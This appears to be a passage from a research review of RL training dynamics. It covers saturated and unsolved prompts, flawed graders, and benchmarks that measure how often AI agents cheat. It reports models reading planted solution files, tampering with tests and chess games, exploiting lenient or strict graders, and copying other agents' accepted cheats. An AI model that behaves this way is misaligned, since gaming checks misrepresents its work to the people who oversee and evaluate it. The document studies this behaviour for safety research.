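Including the all-pass groups raised the average score by 2.65 points. About nine tenths of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the full version got 156 of 320 attempts right and the version without all-pass groups got 133. Those attempts cover only 40 problems. The score reported for each of these three benchmarks is also the best from repeated tests during training, which favours lucky peaks on a small test. The method is also sensitive to its constant, doing no better than GRPO with $\alpha = 0.05$ and worse with $\alpha = 0.3$.

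The row with fixed rewards fits the theory better. Giving every passing response the same reward adds little information on a saturated prompt, and here it gained almost nothing over GRPO. Any benefit of RL-ZVP has to come from entropy weighting, which adds information that the grader's scores do not contain.

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gets a nonzero advantage from all-pass groups in a simpler way. It computes the baseline as if the group contained one extra pass and one extra fail. After eight passes out of eight, the baseline is 9/10 instead of 1, so every pass lies slightly above it. This resembles the imaginary zero rewards that Yang and colleagues add. The adjusted baseline is one part of a method that also samples more responses to all-fail prompts and discards surplus failures. The whole method cut training compute by about 48% without losing accuracy,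 but we can't tell from that figure whether the all-pass groups helped.

Both methods weaken the first safety claim, that training pressure stops once the model reaches the cap. If all 16 responses in a group use an exploit, RL-ZVP gives each one a positive advantage, so training keeps strengthening the exploit.

### Rubrics for tied coding attempts

Ties also disappear if the grader makes finer distinctions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which fix a bug over many turns by reading files, editing code and running commands. Normally, a test suite checks at the end whether the fix works. With that reward, all attempts scored the same in 34.3% of groups, and the trainer had to discard or replace those groups.

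The researchers replaced the test results with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each task. A typical criterion is whether the agent found the relevant code or checked that its edit had not broken anything else. A stronger model wrote the rubrics in advance by comparing old attempts that had passed the tests with ones that had failed. During training, the agent stopped after 40 turns, and a second model judged the unfinished attempt against the rubric. Only 9.9% of groups had attempts too similar to rank, and the trainer set those groups aside.

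The 9-billion-parameter agent trained with rubrics fixed 51.6% of held-out bugs, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. Rubric training also used 52.7% fewer tokens. Keeping test results as the reward but updating only the first 40 turns gave 49.8%, so the small gain came from the rubrics rather than the shorter attempts. The reported error margins cover noise in testing but not variation between training runs, which could account for a two-point difference.

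Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the tied groups were all-pass, and they used rubrics for every group, not just to break ties. Still, the experiment suggests that rubrics could make a mastered coding prompt useful again. Sixteen attempts that all pass the tests can differ in how carefully the agent worked, and a rubric could lower the score of one that passed by using an exploit.

The rubric is an imperfect grader, though. When one of two attempts passed the tests and the other failed, the rubric preferred the passing one only 60.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from attempts that were good up to turn 40 but failed later, and some of it is surely error. A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues,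 2026), a small model did so by adding brackets and formatting tags to its answers. Rubrics would therefore restore a learning signal on mastered prompts, but some of that signal would reward exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

### Learning from one solved example

A model can keep improving on test problems after it has mastered its only training prompt, which would not happen if mastered prompts taught nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. All but 8.6 points of that gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. The model soon solved the training problem almost every time, but its test accuracy kept rising long afterwards. Kim and colleagues cite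 the result as evidence that intensive training on one problem can match training on more than a thousand.

This doesn't contradict the algebra, because "almost every time" still allows some failures. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each. At a pass rate of 0.99, about ten of the 128 groups would still contain both passes and failures. In an ordinary run, the problem would appear once per epoch, and usually all eight responses would pass. The training objective also included an entropy bonus, which acts on every response whether or not the rewards in its group differ.

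The experiment is evidence that saturated prompts can still be useful. A few failures per step on one problem, together with the entropy bonus, were enough to improve a model's performance on hundreds of other problems. But the training used about a thousand responses per step, nearly all of them correct, an inefficiency that failure-prefix conditioning is meant to avoid.

### Unanimous groups as an anchor

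Kaddour found a case where removing unanimous groups made the results much worse. In the toy task with sequences of eight tokens, plain GRPO ended with an error rate of 6.3%. When Kaddour set the loss of every unanimous group to zero, the error rate rose to 29.7%, averaged over 30 runs.

These groups affected training even though their advantages were zero, because this version of GRPO includes a KL penalty that holds the model close to its state at the time of sampling, and it trains on each batch four times. On the first pass, the model hasn't moved, so a unanimous group has no effect. By the second pass, the mixed groups have changed the model, and the unanimous groups, which Kaddour describes as an anchor, pull it back through the penalty.

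Most groups were all-fail at the start, so the masking removed most of the KL penalty when the few mixed groups had their strongest effect on the policy. In a separate test on a similar task with groups of eight, removing the penalty altogether raised GRPO's error from 27.6% to 92.5%, which supports this explanation.

The result is weak evidence about mastered prompts in runs like DAPO's. Those runs have no KL penalty, so unanimous groups can't act as an anchor, and dynamic sampling replaces these groups instead of leaving gaps in the batch. Kaddour's GRPO was also erratic on this task. Training on each batch twice instead of once raised the error from 4.3% to 37.6%, a larger increase than masking caused. The result is more relevant to runs with a KL penalty, where dropping unanimous groups also removes part of the penalty.

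### Better on easy questions, worse on hard ones

Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with a rule-based grader and sorted the test questions by how well the starting model did on their category and difficulty level. The model did not improve most on hard questions late in training, even though hard prompts supply a growing share of the update as easy prompts saturate.

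| Starting accuracy of the category | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| Above 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

Every group of questions improved over the first 250 steps. After that, only the easiest group continued to improve. The other four lost between 0.9 and 2.3 points but stayed well above their starting level. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as a mild form of reward hacking, in which the model concentrates on easy questions to collect reward.

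The figures don't fit that interpretation very well. The largest drop, 2.3 points, is in the second-easiest group, while the hardest questions dropped only 0.9. Easy prompts also influence the update less as the model masters them, particularly under the Dr. GRPO variant used here. Overfitting is at least as plausible. Late updates are noisier because they use fewer mixed groups, and the model may learn peculiarities of the remaining training prompts that don't help on new ones.

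The last column supports the view that the late updates were at fault. That run used gradient regularisation, a penalty on the size of the gradient that steers training towards solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward. All five groups ended higher than they were at step 250 of the same run.

The experiment is relevant to the second safety claim because it shows that training pressure can move to hard prompts without making the model better at hard questions. What the model learns from those prompts depends on the quality of the signal, which seems to have been poor after step 250 in this run, even with a rule-based grader.

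### Are dropped prompts forgotten?

A model could lose its ability on a prompt after training stops using it. DAPO protects against this by discarding groups rather than prompts, so training on a mastered prompt resumes if the model starts to fail it again. Rules that remove prompts permanently, such as ScaleRL's, lack this protection. Methods that skip prompts based on predictions offer partial protection, since they detect a decline only if they sample the prompt again or their predictor picks it up.

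Khatri and colleagues justify permanent removal by observing that a prompt usually stays easy once it has become easy. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a model on the 2,898 unsaturated questions, leaving out the 4,602 it had mastered, and its accuracy on MATH500, whose questions come from the same source, rose from 83.5% to 86.0%. Training on all the questions raised it to 84.5%. If leaving out mastered questions caused widespread forgetting, accuracy on similar questions should have fallen.

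Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised run shows that a model can get worse during training, but that run discarded no prompts, and performance declined least on the easiest questions. Ellison and colleagues considered forgetting when they designed Aperture. They gave a score of zero to prompts whose pass rate was lower after the trial run than before it, because the decline was as likely to be forgetting as a useful return to medium difficulty.

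All of this evidence is indirect. Benchmark averages could hide losses on particular prompts, and maths problems are similar enough that practice on some probably maintains the skills for others. A mastered prompt would be more at risk if no other prompt trained the same skill. A developer could check for losses by sampling each dropped prompt again at the end of training, but none of these experiments includes that test.

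## Audits: whether the prompts that stay unsolved have worse graders

The second safety claim requires both that training pressure move to harder prompts and that those prompts have worse graders than the ones that dropped out. ZAYA1's developers listed flawed graders among the causes of stalled training, but a stalled run doesn't show how common such graders are or which prompts have them. Audits can show both because they compare the grader's verdicts with what the task required.

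### Lenient and strict graders

A lenient grader accepts wrong responses, and a strict one rejects right responses. These errors move the measured pass rate in opposite directions. Let $c$ be the share of responses that are really correct, $s$ the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, and $\ell$ the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Then

$$p = c(1-s) + (1-c)\,\ell.$$

| Grader | Pass rate when 90% are correct | Pass rate when all are correct |
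|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 1 |
| Accepts half of the wrong responses | 0.95 | 1 |
| Rejects half of the correct responses | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rejects every correct response | 0 | 0 |

A lenient grader makes a prompt saturate sooner. With groups of 16, raising the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the share of groups in which every response passes. A grader that rejects half of the correct responses has a more lasting effect, because its prompt keeps producing mixed groups even after the model has mastered the task. The prompt leaves the batch only if the model learns whatever separates the accepted answers from the rejected ones.

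### How often tests accept a wrong patch

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for lenient graders in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix the bug, and hidden tests check it. Rajan had a language model write deliberately wrong patches and ran each project's own tests on them. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, about 28.5%. On nine of those tasks, a wrong patch passed on the first attempt. On the other five, one passed in a later round, when the attacking model could read why its earlier patches had failed.

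The same attack, limited to one attempt per task, succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. Another four sampled tasks gave no usable result. So small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The SWE-bench sample is larger but comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan also counts an attack as successful whenever the tests pass, which assumes that the attacking model really wrote a wrong patch.

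Rajan then compared the 14 flagged tasks with the other 35, using the published results of 134 model submissions. Pass rates were 25.64 points higher on the flagged tasks, and 14.14 points higher when comparing tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult. Of the 134 submissions, 123 did better on the flagged tasks.

Rajan's 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points is too narrow because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. Adding more submissions can't rule out that the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easier in some way the ratings missed. If pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between an average over 14 tasks and one over 35 has a standard error of about 11 points. The result fits the formula above, but it is weak evidence by itself.

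If the gap is real, it is evidence against the simple version of the safety claim. Responses pass lenient tests more often, so tasks with those tests saturate and leave the batch earlier. An exploit may well have become established on these tasks by then, but they wouldn't dominate late training.

### Why unsolved tasks collect broken graders

Strict graders accumulate among the unsolved tasks by simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 tasks, of which 5% have a grader so broken that no correct response can pass. If the model solves 90% of the 950 sound tasks, 95 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones remain unsolved, so about a third of the unsolved tasks are broken. The share grows as the model improves:

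| Sound tasks the model solves | Sound tasks left | Broken tasks left | Broken share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

No grader gets worse in this example. The sound tasks leave and the broken ones stay.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect in image recognition, using a standard test set in which people had relabelled all 50,000 images. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only about a fifth of the mislabelled images were in that last group, since at least one classifier usually reproduced the wrong label. Broken items can therefore make up a growing share of what stays unsolved even if they can be solved, as long as they stay unsolved more often than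 sound ones.

Selecting examples that a model fails on doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A, a published set of images that a classifier failed on, has about 10% wrong labels by Guo's estimate, no more than the ordinary test set. After the screening, people picked out clear images of single objects, which may explain why the share isn't higher.

### Coding tasks that models keep failing

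OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
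- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI calls these tests "narrow" and "wide", but both kinds are strict in the sense used here, because they reject correct work. The engineers were unlikely to find many lenient tests, because lenient tests don't cause failures. They also had no comparison group, since they didn't examine the tasks that o3 reliably solved.

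The choice of tasks seems to affect which flaw an audit finds. SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has had two audits with quite different results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) used an automatic filter to flag suspicious tasks from models' failed attempts for closer inspection. Engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, and only 9.4% had weak tests as the main problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks in which lenient tests were the most common issue.

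Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, using a training set instead of a benchmark. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests that grade the fixes. Two language models judged whether each check in the tests followed from the bug report, without knowing how often anyone had solved the task. When either model objected to a check, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the report, and the researchers checked whether the tests rejected it.

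Separately, a 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the tasks it never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. With labels that human annotators had produced for another study, the figures were 61% and 21%. The researchers then gave the model 16 more tries at the never-solved tasks, with a larger budget. As the arithmetic predicts, the tests rejected correct fixes on more of the tasks it still failed (79%) than of those it now solved (34%).

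The best evidence that these verdicts are right comes from repairing the tasks. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the bug report, the number of passes out of eight rose by 2.1 on average, while it did not rise for unchanged tasks. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the same pattern in another collection. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those with no successful attempts, according to an automated judge.

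Zhang and colleagues also looked for lenient tests in tasks they had already cleared of strict ones. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, at least 26.1% were wrong, usually because they broke something the tests didn't cover. The share of wrong patches stayed between 19% and 36% whether the model passed once in eight attempts or nearly every time.

That flat share suggests that the tests are more lenient on easier tasks, where the model produces fewer wrong patches. Suppose a model passes a hard task once in eight attempts and an easy one seven times in eight. If 26% of passes are wrong in both cases, the tests accept about 4% of the wrong patches on the hard task and about 65% on the easy one. This rough calculation supports the view that leniency helps tasks pass sooner. Hard tasks still have the problem, because about a quarter of their rare passes are undeserved.

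### Wrong answers among hard maths problems

There is less evidence in mathematics. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports an error rate of "15", presumably per cent, from a manual inspection of open-rs, a training set of 7,000 problems, but gives no sample size. Some problems looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had wrong reference answers.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and maths exams, describes how the developers checked their answer keys after noticing that some were wrong. A strong model's first attempt matched the key on about 80% of the questions, and up to 20 further attempts raised the total to about 92%. The remaining 8% or so includes both wrong keys and questions that were too hard for the checking model, so it isn't the error rate of the keys.

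Even with a correct answer key, a program can fail to recognise a correct answer, as in the training run from *TinyV*. *TinyV* also reports a larger check, in which two language models regraded 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had marked wrong. Both models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The most common cause of the grader's errors was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting. A manual check of 200 responses that the models had agreed were correct found one mistake.

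Developers already treat a model's persistent failure on a problem as a sign that the reference answer may be wrong. *Magistral* (2025) describes dropping maths problems on which most of a model's responses agree with each other but not with the reference. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) says that problems a strong model always fails are often ambiguous or mislabelled.

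But an unsolved problem can also be sound. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, collected problems that small models fail and kept only those whose reference answer a much stronger model could reproduce. Of the 181 problems in the final benchmark, 41 remained unsolved after each of 11 base models had made 1,024 attempts. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) adds that some problems with no passes are within the model's ability, but ordinary sampling misses the solution. None of these sources compares the rate of wrong reference answers on the hardest problems with the rate on the rest, as the SWE-Gym audit does for code.

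### Which flawed prompts the model learns from

An unsolved prompt with a broken grader wastes computation, but it can't mislead the model while every response fails. Zhang and colleagues traced strict tests through three training runs on their 512 original tasks, with groups of eight:

| Tasks with strict tests | Share of all tasks | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
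| Sometimes solved before training | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The tasks with the highest rate of broken graders supplied almost none of the learning signal. Nearly all the effect of strict tests on training came from tasks the model sometimes passed. Tasks with strict tests made up 19.5% of both the sometimes-solved tasks and the mixed groups, so they were no more common in the learning signal than among the tasks the model could solve. The true figure may be nearer 13%, since two human checkers confirmed only 25 of 37 sampled verdicts on such tasks.

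This is the most direct test of the link, and it supports the safety claim only in part. Unsolved prompts have worse graders, but the prompts that produce mixed groups did not have unusually bad ones in these runs. The share of bad graders among mixed-group prompts could still rise later in training, as sound tasks saturate and partly strict ones don't. The published figures don't show whether it did, because they pool all 80 steps, which cover the data two and a half times.

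Filtering by pass rate doesn't remove the problem. When the researchers replaced the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones, tasks with strict tests still supplied 19.9% of the mixed groups. Averaged over three runs, training on audited tasks of matched difficulty gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the original tasks, while the pass-rate filter brought no consistent gain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter aimed at both flaws, which removed tasks that agents repeatedly failed and every task that a test agent managed to hack. The report acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken.

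### Passing when the right answer fails

Strict graders, rather than lenient ones, should therefore be common among the prompts that stay unsolved longest. A strict grader can still encourage cheating, because if it rejects the right answer, the model can pass only in some other way.

A response can pass by knowing a detail that the task never gave. In one SWE-Gym task, the bug report asks for a deprecation warning without specifying the wording, but the test requires the exact sentence from the original project. All eight responses in one group added a warning, and only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Training on such a group rewards memory of the project's code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that the description doesn't require. These responses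 may also have fixed the bug, so they are borderline exploits at most.

An agent can also look up the original fix, which passes even the strictest tests because they were written for it. In training data described in *The Verification Horizon*, 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 72% of those in which the agent retrieved solution material and 41% of those in which it tampered with the test machinery. The rate for tampering may be lower because agents resort to it when they are stuck.

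Some graders accept only a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests were copied from a faulty version of a program, in which "is not one of" behaved like "is one of", so an agent fails if it implements the operator correctly. Similarly, when a maths problem has a wrong reference answer, a correct answer fails, but a model that has memorised the error can pass. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some weaker models may have done this.

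On such a prompt, honest responses can't earn as much reward as the exploit, however capable the model becomes. If only one response in a group finds the exploit, it gets the large advantage of a lone pass. In the SWE-Gym runs, though, the model's pass rate on never-solved tasks with strict tests stayed at only 0.8% during training, compared with 7.6% on never-solved tasks that had passed the audit. That model had 9 billion parameters and couldn't see the tests, so the figure is weak evidence about a stronger agent with access to the grader.

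## Tests of finished models: cheating on easy and hard tasks

The small model in the SWE-Gym runs couldn't see the tests that graded it. Larger agents can often open files, read a grader's code or find a leaked answer, and several research teams have measured how often finished models do so. These measurements show how often a model uses an available exploit, and therefore how likely an exploit is to appear in a group of responses. They involve no training, so they can't show whether reward makes an exploit more common. The second safety claim holds only if models use available exploits more often when the honest task is harder.

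### Planted shortcuts in three games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) introduced Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a test in which a program detects cheating, so nobody has to judge transcripts. The test, released in May 2026, gives the model text-based games from the TextArena collection, each with a simulated file system. The researchers planted shortcuts there, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code that permits illegal moves. The program records a hack whenever the model opens the file or uses the bug.

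The tests used three single-player games and varied the difficulty of each by changing one number. In Wordle, the player deduces a secret five-letter word from coloured hints. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In 15-Puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order.

| Game | What changes | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Level 5 |
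|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus each played every game ten times at each difficulty level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent as difficulty increased. In one transcript from the hardest version of Wordle, the model noted that it had only two guesses, found the bug, decided to use it and then also looked for the solution file.

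The paper plots the rates without listing them, and each is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten games. If a model cheats in three games out of ten, its true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Even a rise from two games in ten to seven would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The overall trend is more reliable, because each difficulty level has 150 games in total, which gives the average rate a standard error of about four percentage points.

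Roth and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, meaning that the rate never drops from one level to the next. But with ten games per data point, if a model's true rate climbed from 10% to 50% in equal steps, its measured rate would still dip at least once about 70% of the time by chance. So either most of the rises were steeper than this, or "monotonic" describes the general trend.

Some of the recorded hacks may also be innocent. The basic instruction tells the model that it can access the user's files and doesn't forbid opening any of them, so a model might read the solution file out of curiosity, as the paper acknowledges. But in several transcripts, models call a shortcut a cheat or an exploit before using it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found explicit reasoning behind many of the exploits. *The State of Reward Hacking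 in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives Thaman's figure as 72% of episodes. Most of the cheating is therefore probably not accidental.

### The same method on coding tasks

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks, such as recovering a database or compiling old software. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder that the agent could open, and used a monitor to log any access. Five agents attempted every task under five versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

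| Model | No added instruction | "Avoid hacking" | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

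The first column should be read leniently, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the work without it.

The researchers compared difficulty using the runs with the general "avoid hacking" instruction. They sorted the tasks by how long models took to solve them in the runs where the folder was off limits. The 40 easy tasks took up to five minutes, the 27 medium ones took five to 15 minutes, and the 22 hard ones took longer or no model solved them. Agents tended to cheat more on the harder tasks, which agrees with the result from the games. But the comparison averages over all five models, and Gemini accounts for 52 of the 113 runs that involved cheating under this instruction, so the trend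 could come largely from Gemini.

### Difficulty or length?

Hard tasks usually take longer, which gives an agent more time to come across a shortcut. On the coding tasks, nobody can separate the effect of extra time from the effect of difficulty, because the researchers defined difficulty by solving time. The games partly share this problem. Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven.

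A longer run of tasks can be more likely to include cheating even if no single task gets harder. In another TextArena experiment, three models played runs of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the planted solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Thaman's benchmark is better suited to measuring the effect of length because it includes both separate tasks and chains of tasks, and uses chain length as a proxy for longer work.

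Wordle is the clearest of the three games for testing difficulty. Its harder levels allow fewer guesses, which makes the games shorter, so more time to play can't explain a rise in cheating. Opening files doesn't use up a guess at any level. Roth and colleagues use Wordle transcripts to illustrate how difficulty changes a model's behaviour, but ten games per model at each level are thin evidence by themselves.

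The timing of the cheating on the coding tasks also suggests that task length isn't the whole explanation. Half of the agents' first visits to the planted files came in the first quarter of a run, and most came in the first half, so extra time at the end of a long task would add few new cases. The timing is also evidence against the idea that agents cheat as a last resort, because many cheated before they could have tried very hard to solve the task. They may have judged its difficulty from the description, or looked through the available files before starting.

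Models also cheat less when cheating takes more effort. In a further Wordle test, the researchers made the solution file harder to find in steps, from a stated location to an encrypted file among many decoys, and cheating fell at each step. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every game when the instructions gave the file's location and never when they had to find it. This suggests that a hard training prompt is dangerous mainly when its grader is easy to fool. Otherwise, the prompt just produces groups in which every response fails.

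### Tasks with no honest solution

Some benchmarks can be passed only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding problems and changes their tests to contradict the description. A program that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate directly measures how often a model cheats.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also tested all their models except Gemini 3.1 Pro on *ImpossibleBench*. These four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. The ranking of the models also changed between tests, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often of the four on the command-line tasks but least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

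In the impossible tasks of *ImpossibleBench*, the description and the tests conflict. A model might reasonably take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants, and fitting the program to them then looks less like cheating. Hard but solvable tasks have no such conflict, so the high cheating rates on *ImpossibleBench* can't be treated as the hardest case in a comparison of easy and hard tasks.

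These tests are more relevant to the broken graders that collect among unsolved training prompts. A strict test that rejects every correct solution puts the model in much the same position as *ImpossibleBench* does. If a model used an exploit in 78% of its responses to such a prompt, about 98% of groups of 16 would be mixed, and each of those groups would reward the exploits over the honest attempts. The 78% is far above the 0.8% pass rate of the small model in the SWE-Gym runs, which suggests that a prompt that is harmless for one model can elicit exploits from another. But the 78% comes from a finished model on purpose-built tasks, and a model still in training may behave differently.

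Some models also tried to cheat at chess when they had no realistic way to win honestly. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to cheat in 36% of 123 runs. Measuring how difficulty affects cheating would also require games against opponents the models can beat.

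Developers also test models on impossible tasks of their own and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6. In the computer-use tasks, the model operates programs through their graphical interface.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
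|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less in all four conditions. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per condition. If so, the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three attempts. The drop from 31.6% to 3.8% on computer use with the instruction against hacking is much less likely to be due to chance.

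These figures don't form a continuous series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no section on impossible tasks. It reports instead that internal monitoring found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. That rate covers everyday work, most of which offers no reason to cheat, so it isn't comparable with a rate on tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Anthropic (2025) also corrected the impossible-task results in its Claude 4 card several months after publishing it.

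### Instructions and the example of other agents

The wording of the instructions can change the rate of cheating on the same task by a large factor. On the command-line tasks, a general instruction to avoid hacking cut the rate roughly in half for four of the five models, and naming the forbidden files almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the general instruction than without it, as did Opus 4.6 on impossible computer-use tasks. In the TextArena games, an explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate for all five models, but no model's overall rate fell to zero. Threatening to replace the models if they lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less.

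A developer who knows about a flaw can therefore deter models from exploiting it quite well by naming it. In training, though, the dangerous flaws are the ones nobody has noticed, and developers can only use the general instruction against those. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated in about one run in six when given that instruction.

Other agents' behaviour can matter just as much as difficulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen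 none. A test of how difficulty affects cheating therefore has to hold other influences fixed, as the TextArena experiment did.

### Are newer models more honest, or are the tests easier?

In early December 2026, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are "far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks". The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for the older Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7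 scored 50.9%.

Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, although the news report calls them complex. Gray Swan's average also doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. That kind of cheating has little to do with whether the agent could do the task honestly. The low scores are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and an average of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheated one time in five.

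If models cheat more on tasks they find hard, cheating on a fixed benchmark may fall only because newer models find its tasks easier. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the tasks it could solve honestly and on 40% of the tasks it couldn't. If it can solve half the benchmark, its overall rate is 22.5%. A successor with the same two rates that can solve 90% of the benchmark would cheat on only 8.5%. Its developers could report that cheating fell by more than half, although the new model would be just as likely as the old one to cheat on tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

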